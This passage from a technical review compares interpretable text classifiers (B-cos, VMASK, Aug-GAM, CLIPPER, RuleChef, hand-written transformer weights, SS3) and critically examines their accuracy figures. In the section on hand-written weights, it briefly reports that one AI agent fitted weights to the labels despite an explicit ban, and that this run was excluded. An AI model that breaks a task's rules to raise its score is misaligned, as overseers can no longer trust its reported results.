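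When Wang and colleagues went back to the usual loss function, comprehensiveness on HateXplain fell by a surprisingly large 10 points. Removing alignment pressure by setting B to 1 lowered it by only 2.4 points, but had a larger effect in the pointing game, where the score fell by 7 points. Wang and colleagues also computed W(x) · x directly from an ordinary BERT, ignoring the bias terms, and got a comprehensiveness of 44.9, the same as Shapley sampling.

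Five people rated explanations of 50 news texts and 50 forum posts on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated B-cos significantly higher than three post-hoc methods, both for how easy its explanations were to understand and for how much they agreed with them. The texts were short, with fewer than 40 tokens for news and fewer than 25 for posts. The ratings measure plausibility, and nobody tested whether the highlights helped people make better decisions.

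### What the built-in scores leave out

Since the scores add up to the logit, it is tempting to read each one as the word's effect. Two more invented networks show why that is a mistake. Neither has a bias term, and both produce the four logits of the "not happy" example:

- −1.5h − 0.5n + 3.5 × max(0, h − n) gives "happy" a score of −1.5 and "not" a score of −0.5.
- 2h − 4n + 3.5 × max(0, n − h) gives "happy" a score of +2 and "not" a score of −4.

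The scores are for the text that contains both words, where the last term of each formula is zero. They sum to −2 in both networks, and both lists describe the arithmetic correctly. But deleting "happy" raises the logit by 1.5 in either network, while a score of +2 suggests that deleting it would lower the logit. Removing the bias terms makes the scores complete, but the words still interact, and how the interaction is divided between their scores now depends on the network's internal wiring.

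Wang and colleagues found the same thing in practice. The phrase "not good" usually got a sensible total score, but the score for "good" within it was positive in some texts and negative in others.

The scores also treat the attention weights as fixed, although deleting a word changes them. Take the three-word text from the section on post-hoc scores, in which "the", "dull" and "superb" received attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and contributed 0, −1.2 and +1.0. In a network with one attention layer, those contributions are the built-in scores, and the logit is −0.2. If someone deletes "the", the attention on the other two words rises to 0.6 and 0.4, because the weights must add up to 1, and the logit doubles to −0.4, even though "the" had a score of zero. Moving a word can have a similar effect, because attention also depends on position. The deletion tests suggest that B-cos scores rank words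 well on the whole, but a single score doesn't show what deleting that word would do.

Conversion can also change which words a classifier relies on. Of the posts containing "black" in the HateXplain test set, 49% were toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% as toxic, the B-cos version with B = 1.5 labelled 57%, and the version with B = 2.5 labelled 74%. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 102 posts, so the rise from 53% to 57% may be chance, but the rise to 74% is unlikely to be. One harmless post criticised Americans for racist beliefs about several groups. The B = 1.5 version classified it as toxic with 93% confidence, and replacing "blacks" with "whites" lowered this to 9%. The word scores pointed to "blacks", so an auditor would probably have found the fault.

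### Networks that pick words first

Another way to get an exact explanation is to give the classifier only the words that the explanation includes. In a select-then-predict network, a selector processes the whole text and picks some of its words, and a predictor computes the label from those words alone. If the selector picks "dull" and "waste" from a 200-word review, the predictor receives only those two words. The explanation shows which words were picked, but it doesn't score them or show whether each one made the label more or less likely.

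Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed this design in 2016 and trained both parts together, using only the labels of the texts. A penalty kept the selections short and discouraged scattered words. Training is difficult because each word is either selected or not, so a slight change to the selector usually changes nothing and gives no indication of how to improve it. The program has to try random selections and make the successful ones more likely, which is a noisy way to learn. The two parts can also reinforce each other's errors. If the selector happens to pick commas early on, the predictor learns to rely on commas, and better words then appear useless because the predictor hasn't been trained on them.

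FRESH, a later method, avoids joint training. It fine-tunes a BERT on complete texts, keeps the words with the highest attention, and trains a separate BERT on those words. In You and colleagues' reading test, this lowered accuracy by about seven points.

Joint training can reduce accuracy much more. In *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Chen and Ji (2020) built a selection method called L2X into several classifiers. BERT's accuracy fell on all seven datasets, including from 91.8% to 71.8% on IMDB, from 93.6% to 82.6% on AG News and from 96.4% to 93.2% on a set of short questions. L2X was meant to explain networks that were already trained, so these figures don't show how accurate the best jointly trained design would be.

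The loss of accuracy can also be small. Wang and colleagues tested a network trained on the words people marked in HateXplain to predict which words justify a label. It reached 80.1%, within a point of ordinary BERT and ahead of B-cos. But keeping only its top-ranked words lowered the predicted probability by 16.5 points on average, a large drop for a design whose chosen words should be enough for the prediction. Part of the drop may come from the test, which keeps fixed shares of the tokens regardless of how many the network chose.

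Even when the predictor sees only the selected words, those words can be a bad explanation. The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label and signal it through its choice of words. Suppose it picks "the" from every positive review and "a" from every negative one. The predictor soon learns this code and labels the reviews correctly, but seeing that it used only "the" doesn't tell a reader why a review is positive. Less extreme selections can cause the same problem, since a choice between two equally sensible words can also carry some information about the label. FRESH removes the incentive to develop a code because its selector is finished before the predictor starts learning, but the selection may still depend on the label that the first BERT reached. One could check for this problem by training a classifier on the positions of the chosen words without the words themselves.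 If it does much better than guessing, the selection is revealing the label.

### Learned word masks

Chen and Ji's own method, the variational word mask (VMASK), reportedly makes a classifier more interpretable and more accurate. It adds a layer directly after the one that turns words into numbers. The layer learns a probability r for each word in the vocabulary. During training it keeps the word with probability r and otherwise replaces its numbers with zeros. In use, it multiplies the word's numbers by r. Training maximises

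ln(probability of the correct label) + β × (sum over the words of −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r))

where β sets the balance between the two parts. A word adds 0.69 to the sum if r is 0.5 and only 0.33 if r is 0.9. Each r therefore stays near 0.5 unless keeping or dropping the word helps with the labels. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, sentiment words, including rare ones such as "craveable", had values above 0.8, while the most frequent words stayed around 0.5.

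Unlike the usual word scores, these numbers have no sign, and each word has the same number in every text. "Excellent" and "awful" could both have 0.9. The numbers also don't hide words from the rest of the network, since a word at 0.5 is still passed on at half strength.

The claim about accuracy rests on three kinds of network and seven datasets, and VMASK beat the unmodified network in all 21 cases. For BERT the gains were small:

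| Dataset | Test texts | BERT | BERT with VMASK | Additional correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 91.80% | 93.04% | 310 |
| Yelp | 38,000 | 96.42% | 96.80% | about 144 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 93.59% | 94.24% | about 49 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 92.25% | 92.26% | less than 1 |
| TREC questions | 500 | 96.40% | 97.00% | 3 |

The gains on SST-2 and TREC are too small to support a conclusion. The gain on IMDB is too large to be due to chance in the test sample, but the ordinary BERT in Wang and colleagues' experiments reached 94.06%, a percentage point above BERT with VMASK. The two papers split the data differently, but the comparison still suggests that VMASK improved a baseline that was weaker than it could have been.

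The source of the gain is also unclear. Chen and Ji added the mask layer to a BERT that they had already fine-tuned and then trained the two together, so the masked version may simply have had more training. Hiding words at random could also help, regardless of the learned probabilities. Madsen and colleagues' masked fine-tuning, which learns no such probabilities, also matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning. Testing a version of VMASK with the same r for every word would have shown whether the learned probabilities caused the gain. The 21 results do support the claim that a soft mask of this kind doesn't reduce accuracy.

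To test interpretability, Chen and Ji deleted the five words that LIME scored highest. On SST-2 this lowered BERT's predicted probability by 36 points without VMASK and by 47 with it. On Yelp the two drops differed by only 0.2 points. As with B-cos, this compares two networks. It suggests that the network with VMASK depends more heavily on a few words, which makes a short explanation more complete, but finding those words still requires LIME, which is separate from the network.

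A soft mask, with values anywhere between 0 and 1, may preserve a classifier's accuracy because it hides so little. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to mask the input of a finished classifier that assigns DNA sequences to four broad groups of organisms. With the soft mask, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.4%. When they rounded every mask value to 0 or 1, it fell to 76.4%. Part of that drop arises because neither network had trained with rounded masks. But a token with a mask value of 0.25 also keeps the direction of its original vector, which is only shortened, and the classifier can evidently still use it. Highlighting one passage and greying out the rest therefore looks like a selection, even though the classifier may be using the grey text as well.

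### Larger and generative models

The near-equal accuracy of B-cos classifiers has been shown only for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which have between about 65 and 125 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also converted two generative models, GPT-2 small and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using a B of only 1.1 and further training on 500,000 and 4 million sentences respectively. They tested how well these models predict text, but not how well they classify it.

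GPT-2's prediction error fell slightly, from 3.10 to 3.04, and Llama's rose from 2.51 to 2.64. The paper labels these figures perplexity, but they are about the right size for the logarithm of perplexity. If they are logarithms, Llama's perplexity rose by about 14%, which is not negligible.

The word scores did well on tasks where one earlier word determines the right continuation. In "Katherine can't help herself", for instance, the model should choose "herself" over "himself" because of "Katherine". On a scale where 1 means the deciding word always ranks first, the converted Llama scored 0.70 on grammar and 0.99 on sentences about who receives an object. The comparison method, hiding one token at a time in the original Llama, scored 0.62 and 0.48.

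These results don't show how much accuracy a large classifier would lose in the conversion. The fine-tuned Llama that beat RoBERTa in Cunha and colleagues' benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues did not convert a classifier of that size.

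## Transparent classifiers built with large language models

The networks in the previous section must run every time someone classifies a text, and most of their computation remains hard to follow. People can instead use a language model only to build the classifier. The finished classifier is a table of phrase scores or a short program that makes predictions without the language model. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) proposed this approach because a language model contains a lot of information about words that are missing from a small training set.

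Some systems that sound similar still need a neural network at run time. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses rules in plain words, but a language model has to read each new text and decide whether a rule applies. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers a compact rule from a fine-tuned classifier, but a trained neural network has to work out the rule's yes-or-no inputs from the text. Classifiers trained on summaries that a language model writes have the same limitation. People can read the last step of such systems but can't trace the decision back to the words in the text.

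### Aug-GAM, a table of phrase scores

Singh and colleagues call their main method Aug-GAM, after "generalized additive model", a statistical term for models that add up separate contributions. They build the classifier in four steps:

1. The program cuts every training text into words and short phrases. It chooses the maximum phrase length by testing several on held-back training data.
2. It runs each phrase through BERT on its own, without the rest of the text, and averages the output into one list of 768 numbers, called an embedding.
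3. For each text, it adds up the embeddings of all the phrases.
4. It fits a constant b and one list of 768 weights, w, to these sums, with a penalty on large weights.

If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the embeddings of a text's phrases, the logit is

logit = b + w · (φ₁ + φ₂ + …) = b + w · φ₁ + w · φ₂ + …

The second form is what makes the classifier transparent. Each product w · φ depends on one phrase alone, so the program can compute it once and store it as that phrase's score. An invented example with only two numbers per embedding and w = (2, −1) shows the conversion:

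| Phrase | Embedding φ | Score w · φ |
|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | +1.8 |
| not | (0.1, 0.5) | −0.3 |
| not good | (−0.9, 0.6) | −2.4 |
| Sum | (0.2, 1.3) | −0.9 |

Adding the embeddings first and adding the scores first both give −0.9. After the conversion, the classifier looks up phrases in a table and adds their scores, exactly as a bag-of-phrases classifier does.

The two classifiers differ in how they learn the scores. An ordinary bag-of-phrases classifier learns a separate weight for each phrase, and most phrases are rare. In Financial Phrasebank, a set of sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases occur only once in the training texts. Aug-GAM instead learns 768 weights however many phrases there are, and phrases with similar embeddings get similar scores. It can also score a phrase that wasn't in the training texts by running it through BERT and adding the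 result to the table.

Singh and colleagues tested this with a version trained on single words and word pairs from SST-2, the set of film-review excerpts. They compared its scores for three-word phrases with people's sentiment ratings. The rank correlation was 0.71, versus 0.49 for a bag-of-phrases classifier trained directly on three-word phrases.

### How much accuracy Aug-GAM recovered

The accuracies date from 2022. The last column shows how much of the distance from bag of phrases to fine-tuned BERT Aug-GAM covered:

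| Dataset | Bag of phrases | BERT embeddings, single words | Aug-GAM | Fine-tuned BERT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 85.0% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 98.0% | 60% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 75.0% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 53% |
| SST-2 | 82.8% | 81.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 43% |
| Emotion, tweets in six classes | 89.0% | 87.2% | 89.5% | 93.6% | 11% |

Aug-GAM was four to six points less accurate than BERT on every dataset. On SST-2 its error rate was 13.1%, about 70% higher than BERT's 7.6%. Newer networks are also better than BERT. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in Cunha and colleagues' benchmark reached a macro-F1 of 96.5 on SST-2. Against that score, Aug-GAM closed only about 30% of the gap, although the two studies used different test texts and measures.

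The single-word column is the most relevant to word-by-word explanation. With one score per word, BERT's embeddings barely helped on two datasets and did worse than a plain bag of phrases on the other two. Almost all of Aug-GAM's advantage therefore comes from longer phrases, which can capture interactions such as "not happy".

The gain also depends on starting with an accurate network. The embeddings in the table come from BERT networks that others had already fine-tuned on each dataset. Without this fine-tuning, accuracy with BERT fell to 82.8% on SST-2, the same as for bag of phrases, and to 67.1% on the tweets. For DistilBERT, however, the reported accuracy was higher without fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, which Singh and colleagues don't explain. Embeddings from a fine-tuned RoBERTa raised accuracy on SST-2 to 89.1% but lowered it to 77.8% on the financial sentences.

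Using ready-made networks may also have inflated the results on Financial Phrasebank. Singh and colleagues split that dataset at random, so their test set may have included sentences that someone else had used to fine-tune the network. This overlap would raise the figures for both BERT and Aug-GAM.

### Sending only the hard texts to BERT

A user who can't accept a loss of five points can combine the two classifiers in a cascade. Aug-GAM classifies every text first. If its probability for the chosen label is above a threshold, that label is final. Otherwise, the fine-tuned BERT classifies the text.

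When Aug-GAM handled half of the texts, accuracy averaged 0.53 points lower than with BERT alone, or about five extra errors per 1,000 texts. Giving Aug-GAM a random half would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, half the average gap in the table. The cascade does better because Aug-GAM's probabilities are fairly reliable, so Aug-GAM makes most of its mistakes on texts where its confidence is low.

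Half of the texts then have an exact list of phrase scores, and the other half have a label from BERT and need a post-hoc explanation. The second half contains the difficult cases, where a reader is most likely to want an explanation. The cascade suits a moderator who wants to clear easy cases quickly and have people check the rest, but it doesn't solve the problem for someone who has to justify every decision.

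### Aug-Tree

The same study also used a language model to improve decision trees. An ordinary tree checks at each step whether the text contains one particular phrase, so it needs many steps to cover synonyms. Aug-Tree finds the best phrase in the usual way, then prompts GPT-3 for 100 similar ones. It keeps a suggestion only if adding it doesn't make the split worse on the training texts. A check for "dull" might become a check for "dull", "dreary", "lackluster", "lifeless" or "uninspired".

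About 83 suggestions remained after the program removed duplicates, but on average fewer than one passed the test on the training texts. Aug-Tree improved on ordinary trees but was still far too inaccurate for classifying sentiment. A single tree was right on 57.1% of SST-2 and 61.3% of Rotten Tomatoes, where guessing gives about 50%. A tree makes only a few checks on each text, whereas a sum uses every phrase that has a score.

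### CLIPPER, a classifier made of written rules

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, October 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a method in which a language model writes a classifier's rules one at a time. Each rule is a short piece of Python code that checks whether a text meets certain conditions. The rest of the method follows SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999 that finds its rules by searching through possible combinations of words.

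Both programs use boosting, which makes each new rule concentrate on the examples that the earlier rules got wrong. One of the two classes, usually the rarer one, counts as positive, and a constant favours the other class by default. Each round of CLIPPER has four steps:

1. The program draws up to 100 training examples. Examples with a high weight are more likely to be drawn, and in the first round the only difference in weight comes from the default.
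2. The language model reads them and writes one rule that should match many positive examples and few negative ones.
3. The program tries the rule on all the training examples. It adds up the weights of the positive examples that match (p) and of the negative examples that match (q), and gives the rule a weight of α = ½ ln((p + ε)/(q + ε)). Here ε is 1 divided by twice the number of training examples, which keeps α finite when q is zero.
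4. If √p − √q is high enough to beat the default, the program keeps the rule. It then multiplies the weights of the matching positive examples by e^(−α) and those of the matching negative ones by e^α. Otherwise it discards the rule and adjusts the constant.

Suppose there are 500 training examples, so ε is 0.001, and a rule matches positive examples with a total weight of 0.20 and negative ones with a total weight of 0.01. Then α = ½ ln(0.201/0.011) = 1.45. In the next round, the positive examples that the rule matches keep less than a quarter of their weight, while the negative examples it matches have more than four times their previous weight.

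The program classifies a text by adding the weights of all the matching rules to the constant and choosing the positive class if the total is above zero. This makes it an additive classifier whose terms are rules instead of words. On tabular data, the median number of rules per set was between 4.5 and 13.5, depending on the set-up. Sets of this size are short enough to read in full, although one rule can contain several conditions.

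### Results on text

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two kinds of spam and on single sentences from three kinds of review. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap one. HS-Tree, the best of the established methods they tried on larger training sets, builds a decision tree from TF-IDF values. These are the error rates after training on 750 texts:

| Dataset | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
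|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| YouTube comment spam | 8.3% | 34.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| IMDb reviews | 24.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Average | 14.8% | 26.0% | 21.3% |

CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER on the reviews is large and consistent. SLIPPER's average is worse because of its odd result on YouTube, where its error rate rose with more training data. Without that dataset, CLIPPER's lead shrinks from 11.2 points to 7.7.

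Most of the gain came from choosing better words. When Kumar and colleagues let CLIPPER test only whether particular words were present, as SLIPPER does, its average error was 16.4%, not much higher than its 14.8% with the full text. They attribute its success to the language model's knowledge of language. If the training sample contains "superb", the model can add "outstanding" to the rule even if that word isn't in the sample.

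The language model may also have seen these public datasets in its training. Kumar and colleagues checked this by testing how well classifiers could find papers that used machine learning among 1,138 economics abstracts, labelled after the model's training data ended. CLIPPER still had the lowest error, 6.9% against 8.4% for SLIPPER and 13.4% for HS-Tree. But when CLIPPER could test only for the presence of words, its error was 9.0%, slightly higher than SLIPPER's. A few technical terms probably identify most of these papers, so CLIPPER's lead could be small because the task is easier, rather than because the model had already seen the other datasets.

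Rules worked poorly on a task with many classes. The classifier had to choose which of 55 medical calculators applied, based on a patient's notes. With 3,302 training notes, CLIPPER was right 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%.

The text experiments compared CLIPPER only with other rule and tree learners, not with a fine-tuned network or even logistic regression, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy gap it closes. An error rate of 25% on single review sentences leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a network trained on 750 texts would also make more errors than usual.

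### RuleChef and the cost of unmatched texts

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes another program with the same aim, which revises a whole set of rules at once. A language model writes text patterns from labelled examples, and these are then run on examples it has not seen. The program groups the failures by type and shows some of them to the language model, which proposes changes. The program accepts a change only if the F1 score on the unseen examples doesn't fall or precision improves.

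When two rules disagree, the program follows the one with the higher assigned priority, or the more precise one if their priorities are equal. It lowers the precision estimate for rules with few matches, so a rule that was right both times it applied doesn't outrank one that was right 95 times out of 100.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two programs on BANKING77, a set of customer service questions to a bank. They used five of its 77 categories, such as "exchange rate" and "card arrival", with 40 test questions for each. After training on 200 questions, CLIPPER had an error rate of 8.0% and RuleChef 39.7%. RuleChef's rules matched only about half of the test questions, and the researchers assigned the rest to the most common category. This puts RuleChef at a disadvantage, because it is meant to pass such questions on to another system. RuleChef also ran with the same small model as CLIPPER,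 whereas its developers had used the larger Kimi K2.

This test comes closest to comparing CLIPPER with an accurate neural classifier. Kovács and colleagues had prompted Kimi K2 to label the 200 test questions directly, and it labelled more than 98% of them correctly. They say the questions cover 25 categories, but 200 questions at 40 per category would cover only five. If the two test sets are the same, CLIPPER made at least four times as many errors as the prompted model.

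RuleChef did worse than a fine-tuned Longformer, a transformer for long texts, on the related task of marking personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. RuleChef's 22 rules found 71.9% of the passages, and Longformer found 91.9%. Precision was 73.8% for the rules and 83.6% for Longformer. The rules took only 0.6 milliseconds per document.

One set of RuleChef rules reached an F1 of 83.5 on information with a recognisable format, such as dates and case numbers, but only 44.4 on information that depends on meaning, such as names and places. In classification, pattern-matching rules probably also do well when a fixed phrase indicates the label and badly when the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

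### Writing a transformer's weights by hand

Classifiers that sum phrases or apply a list of rules are limited by their form. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (November 2026) tried to keep the transformer's form and make its contents readable in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They asked an AI agent to write the weights of a small transformer directly in code, without training. Since no algorithm adjusts the weights, the agent must have some idea of what each part should do.

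The agent, usually Claude Opus 5.5, starts with an empty three-layer network. It writes the weights, sees the network's accuracy on 200 visible examples, and revises the code 30 to 50 times. Another language model then checks the work for forbidden training. Mehta and colleagues also rerun the code on altered data to see whether the weights change, since weights that came from the agent's own reasoning should stay the same. They excluded one run in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 fitted weights to the labels despite the ban.

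The best sentiment classifier has three stages:

1. Attention passes the preceding letters to each position, and a neuron for each of 1,515 handwritten word patterns responds if its pattern occurs there.
2. A second attention layer looks back for a negating word and flips positive evidence that comes after it.
3. The last layer adds up the evidence.

The second stage can make a word's effect depend on the words before it, which no table of single-word scores can do. It counts "happy" as positive on its own and as negative after "not", even with other words in between. Its negation rule flips only positive evidence, so "sad" stays negative in "not sad" unless one of the 1,515 patterns covers that phrase. Of the four texts "happy", "sad", "not happy" and "not sad", the negation rule alone gets three right, but so can a plain sum of word scores. The rule's advantage is that it covers all positive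 words, so the agent needn't write a separate entry for "not happy".

For TREC, a set of questions labeled by the type of answer they need, the agent wrote a different kind of classifier. It has about 400 keyword patterns in order of priority, and the first one that matches the question decides the label. For example, "who" at the start means a person, and "where" means a place.

This classifier was right on 87.3% of the 500 test questions. The fine-tuned BERT in Chen and Ji's study was right on 96.4% of its 500 TREC test questions, so the handwritten network made about three and a half times as many errors. Cunha and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of only 68.7 for logistic regression on TREC. These figures suggest that the handwritten rules closed a good part of the gap between logistic regression and BERT, but they don't allow a reliable estimate of how much, because accuracy and macro-F1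 are different measures.

On SST-2 and SNLI, the handwritten networks beat a program that always gives the most common answer, but on MRPC they did not. In SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Mehta and colleagues used small subsets of these datasets and gave each sentence a fixed length of 80 characters, so their SST-2 results aren't comparable with Aug-GAM's.

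### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

To test whether people could understand the handwritten networks, Mehta and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 describe each one in at most 200 words. A new session of the same model, which had not seen the code, tried to rebuild each network from its description. On the four language tasks, the rebuilt networks were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the originals.

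The small loss in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model can write a good classifier without any description. For TREC, when given only the task, the model wrote very long rule lists that were sometimes more accurate than the original network. It is more useful to compare how the rebuilt and original networks behave on individual texts. Their behavior had a correlation of 0.74 when the network was rebuilt from a description and 0.51 when it was written without one. The descriptions therefore conveyed some, but not all, of what was specific to each network.

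For sentiment, 200 words are enough to explain the three stages but not to list 1,515 patterns, so the new session had to choose most of the words itself. The test also used a language model as the reader, so it doesn't show whether a person could follow the network or predict its output.

### What is left of the single word's score

All these classifiers allow exact statements about a text, but few of those statements are about single words. In Aug-GAM, every phrase has a fixed score. If phrases can be up to three words long, a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to six of them: the word itself, two pairs and three triples. Those six scores can be added up to give a total for the word, but five of them also count towards its neighbours. Deleting the word also joins the words on either side into new phrases with their own scores.

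CLIPPER assigns its exact numbers to rules rather than to individual words. For example, an invented spam rule might have a weight of 1.45 and require "free" together with either "prize" or "winner". In a message with "free" and "prize", deleting either word lowers the total by 1.45, although the rule adds 1.45 only once. If the message also contains "winner", deleting "prize" doesn't change the total. Readers can see all of this from the rule, but a list of word scores would have to leave some of it out. Splitting the 1.45 between the words would bring back the problem that Shapley values have with "not happy".

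The handwritten sentiment network comes closest to scoring words, because most of its evidence comes from short word patterns. Suppose "happy" adds 2 to the logit and the flip exactly reverses it. In "not happy", the evidence from "happy" is −2, and "not" has no evidence of its own, but deleting "not" raises the logit by 4. A reader who sees only the evidence would think that "not" doesn't matter, so a complete explanation must include both the scores and the flip. For TREC, the explanation is even shorter, because one keyword pattern decides the label and the other words matter only if that pattern is missing.

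## Accuracy of transparent and opaque classifiers on mental-health text

On film reviews, tweets and financial news, a table of phrase scores came within four to six points of BERT. The comparison is harder for mental-health text because the labels are rarely diagnoses and few studies run a transparent classifier and a neural network on the same posts. Mistakes in preparing the data can also change the reported accuracy more than the choice of classifier does.

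### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label a post is by the forum in which it appeared. Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, mostly used such labels for a collection of posts about anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. A post from a depression forum counts as "depression" even if its author doesn't meet the criteria for the illness. When merging several sources, Boulila and colleagues also counted posts labelled "stress" as anxiety and posts labelled "bipolar" as depression, which blurs the classes further.

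Other collections rely on people who report a diagnosis. The organisers of eRisk, a yearly competition in detecting mental-health risks early, searched Reddit for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and read the matches. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) reports that the organisers accepted only clear mentions of a diagnosis, so "I am depressed" was not enough. The control group may still include people with depression who never wrote about a diagnosis.

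SMHD, a larger Reddit collection, includes 20,406 people found in a similar way. It excludes every post that came from a mental-health forum or contained a mental-health term (Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues, 2023, *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*). A classifier trained on SMHD has to recognise depression from posts about other subjects, which is much harder than recognising a post about depression.

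Questionnaires offer a finer label. The BDI-II, a standard depression questionnaire, covers 21 symptoms, and from 2023 to 2025 one eRisk task was to find sentences that reveal each symptom. Three annotators, one with professional training in psychology, judged the sentences. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* that at least two annotators found 377 sentences relevant to suicidal thoughts, and all three agreed on 300. For feelings of being punished, the figures were 111 and 33. Clinicians' notes are the closest to a diagnosis, but privacy rules make them hard to obtain in large numbers.

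### The trade-off according to a 2026 review

In *An in-depth exploration of machine learning methods for mental health state detection* (2026), Hasan, Shifat and colleagues reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2024. Logistic regression was the most common method, used in 18 of the studies, often as a baseline, but neural networks usually had the highest figures. The researchers call this "a central trade-off between model interpretability and predictive accuracy".

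The highest figures alone can't establish a trade-off, because they come from studies with different people, labels and kinds of data. Some of the 35 studies classified questionnaire answers or brain recordings. The review also counts random forests among the simpler and more interpretable models, although they are not transparent.

Comparisons within single studies vary a great deal. On one set of tweets about depression, a neural network was right 86% of the time and logistic regression 60%. In another study, researchers tried both logistic regression and BERT on distorted thinking in therapy texts, but Hasan and colleagues' review gives only the logistic regression result, a weighted F1 of 0.88. Hasan and colleagues also warn that very few of the studies tested their classifiers on independent data.

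### How SS3 scores words

The best-known attempt to match neural networks with a transparent classifier in this field is SS3, which Burdisso and colleagues designed for posts that arrive one after another. Training consists of counting how often each word occurs in each class. SS3 then computes a value between 0 and 1 for every word in every class:

1. The local value is (count of the word in the class / count of the most frequent word in the class)^σ. The setting σ, usually about 0.5, keeps the most frequent words from dwarfing all others.
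2. The significance is ½ × tanh(4 × (local value − median) / (λ × MAD) − 2) + ½. The median is that of the word's local values in all classes, and MAD is the median distance of those values from it. The result is close to 1 if the word is unusually frequent in this class and close to 0 if it is not.
3. The sanction is (1 − s/(m − 1))^ρ, where m is the number of classes and s is the sum of the word's significance in the other classes. It lowers the value of words that are typical of several classes.
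4. The program multiplies the three numbers.

Burdisso and colleagues illustrate the calculation with news topics:

| Word and class | Local value | Significance | Sanction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", any class | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "bread", food | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| "apple", technology | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

With only two classes, such as "depressed" and "control", the median of a word's two values lies halfway between them, so the higher value is always exactly one MAD above the median. With λ = 1, the printed formula then gives the word a significance of 0.98 in the class where it is more frequent and almost 0 in the other, however small the difference. Even "the" would count almost fully for one class. Burdisso and colleagues show values near zero for such words in their depression classifier, so their program probably handles two classes differently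 from the printed formula.

SS3 classifies a person by adding up the values of their words for each class, and it updates the totals with every new post. Suppose the first post gives totals of 0.3 for "depressed" and 0.5 for "control", and the second adds 0.4 and 0.1. The totals are now 0.7 and 0.6, so SS3 raises an alert because "depressed" has the higher total. For one person in the eRisk data, SS3 raised the alert at the 66th post.

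The difference between the totals is a sum of fixed word scores, so SS3 is an additive classifier with a constant of 0. However, a person stays flagged even if later posts would have changed which total was larger, so an exact explanation of an alert must use only the words written up to the alert.

### SS3 against the neural networks of 2017 and 2018

eRisk scores both accuracy and speed with a measure called ERDE (early risk detection error), where lower is better. In 2017, missing a depressed person cost 1 and a false alarm cost 0.13. A correct alert after k posts cost 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k−50)), which is close to 0 after 30 posts, 0.5 after 50 and close to 1 after 60. The final score is the average cost per person.

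Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez (2019), in *τ-SS3*, added a version that also scores phrases of up to three words, such as "kill myself". They compared both versions with the entries in three eRisk tasks:

| Task | SS3 | SS3 with phrases | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 2017 | 8.12% | 7.70% | 9.68% |
| Depression, 2018 | 6.35% | 6.17% | 6.44% |
| Anorexia, 2018 | 6.69% | 6.26% | 5.96% |

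The entries included recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word, and the best anorexia entry was a convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short stretches of text. SS3 therefore did about as well as the neural networks of the time, and better in 2017. Burdisso and colleagues chose its settings on the training data, but they ran it after the competitions, when the rival results were known.

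SS3's lead also depends on the measure. A stricter version of ERDE penalises alerts that come after more than about five posts. SS3 had the best result on it in 2017, at 12.6%, but a program that never raised an alert would have scored 13.0%. On F1, which ignores speed, SS3 reached 0.52. A variant that also raised an alert when the "depressed" total was growing at least four times as fast as the other total reached 0.54. That would have ranked seventh among the 30 entries, but more than half of the variant's alerts were false.

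Ordinary additive classifiers did almost as well. When Burdisso and colleagues fed in the 2017 data one post at a time, F1 was 0.54 for SS3, 0.53 for logistic regression and 0.55 for a linear SVM. The test set contained only 52 depressed people, so these differences are negligible. But SS3 processed the test set in 3.7 minutes, compared with 71 minutes for logistic regression, because SS3 only has to add each new post to its totals.

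The small dataset probably helped all the additive classifiers. The 2017 training set had 486 people, 83 of them depressed, and a neural network trained from scratch on so few people easily fits accidental patterns. Pretrained transformers such as BERT were not yet available.

### eRisk since 2018

The organisers added self-harm to the competition in 2019 and gambling in 2021. In 2025 they began to provide whole Reddit conversations instead of one person's posts. CLEF eRisk's *Call for Participation* describes a 2026 task in which entrants try to detect depression by interacting with fine-tuned language models.

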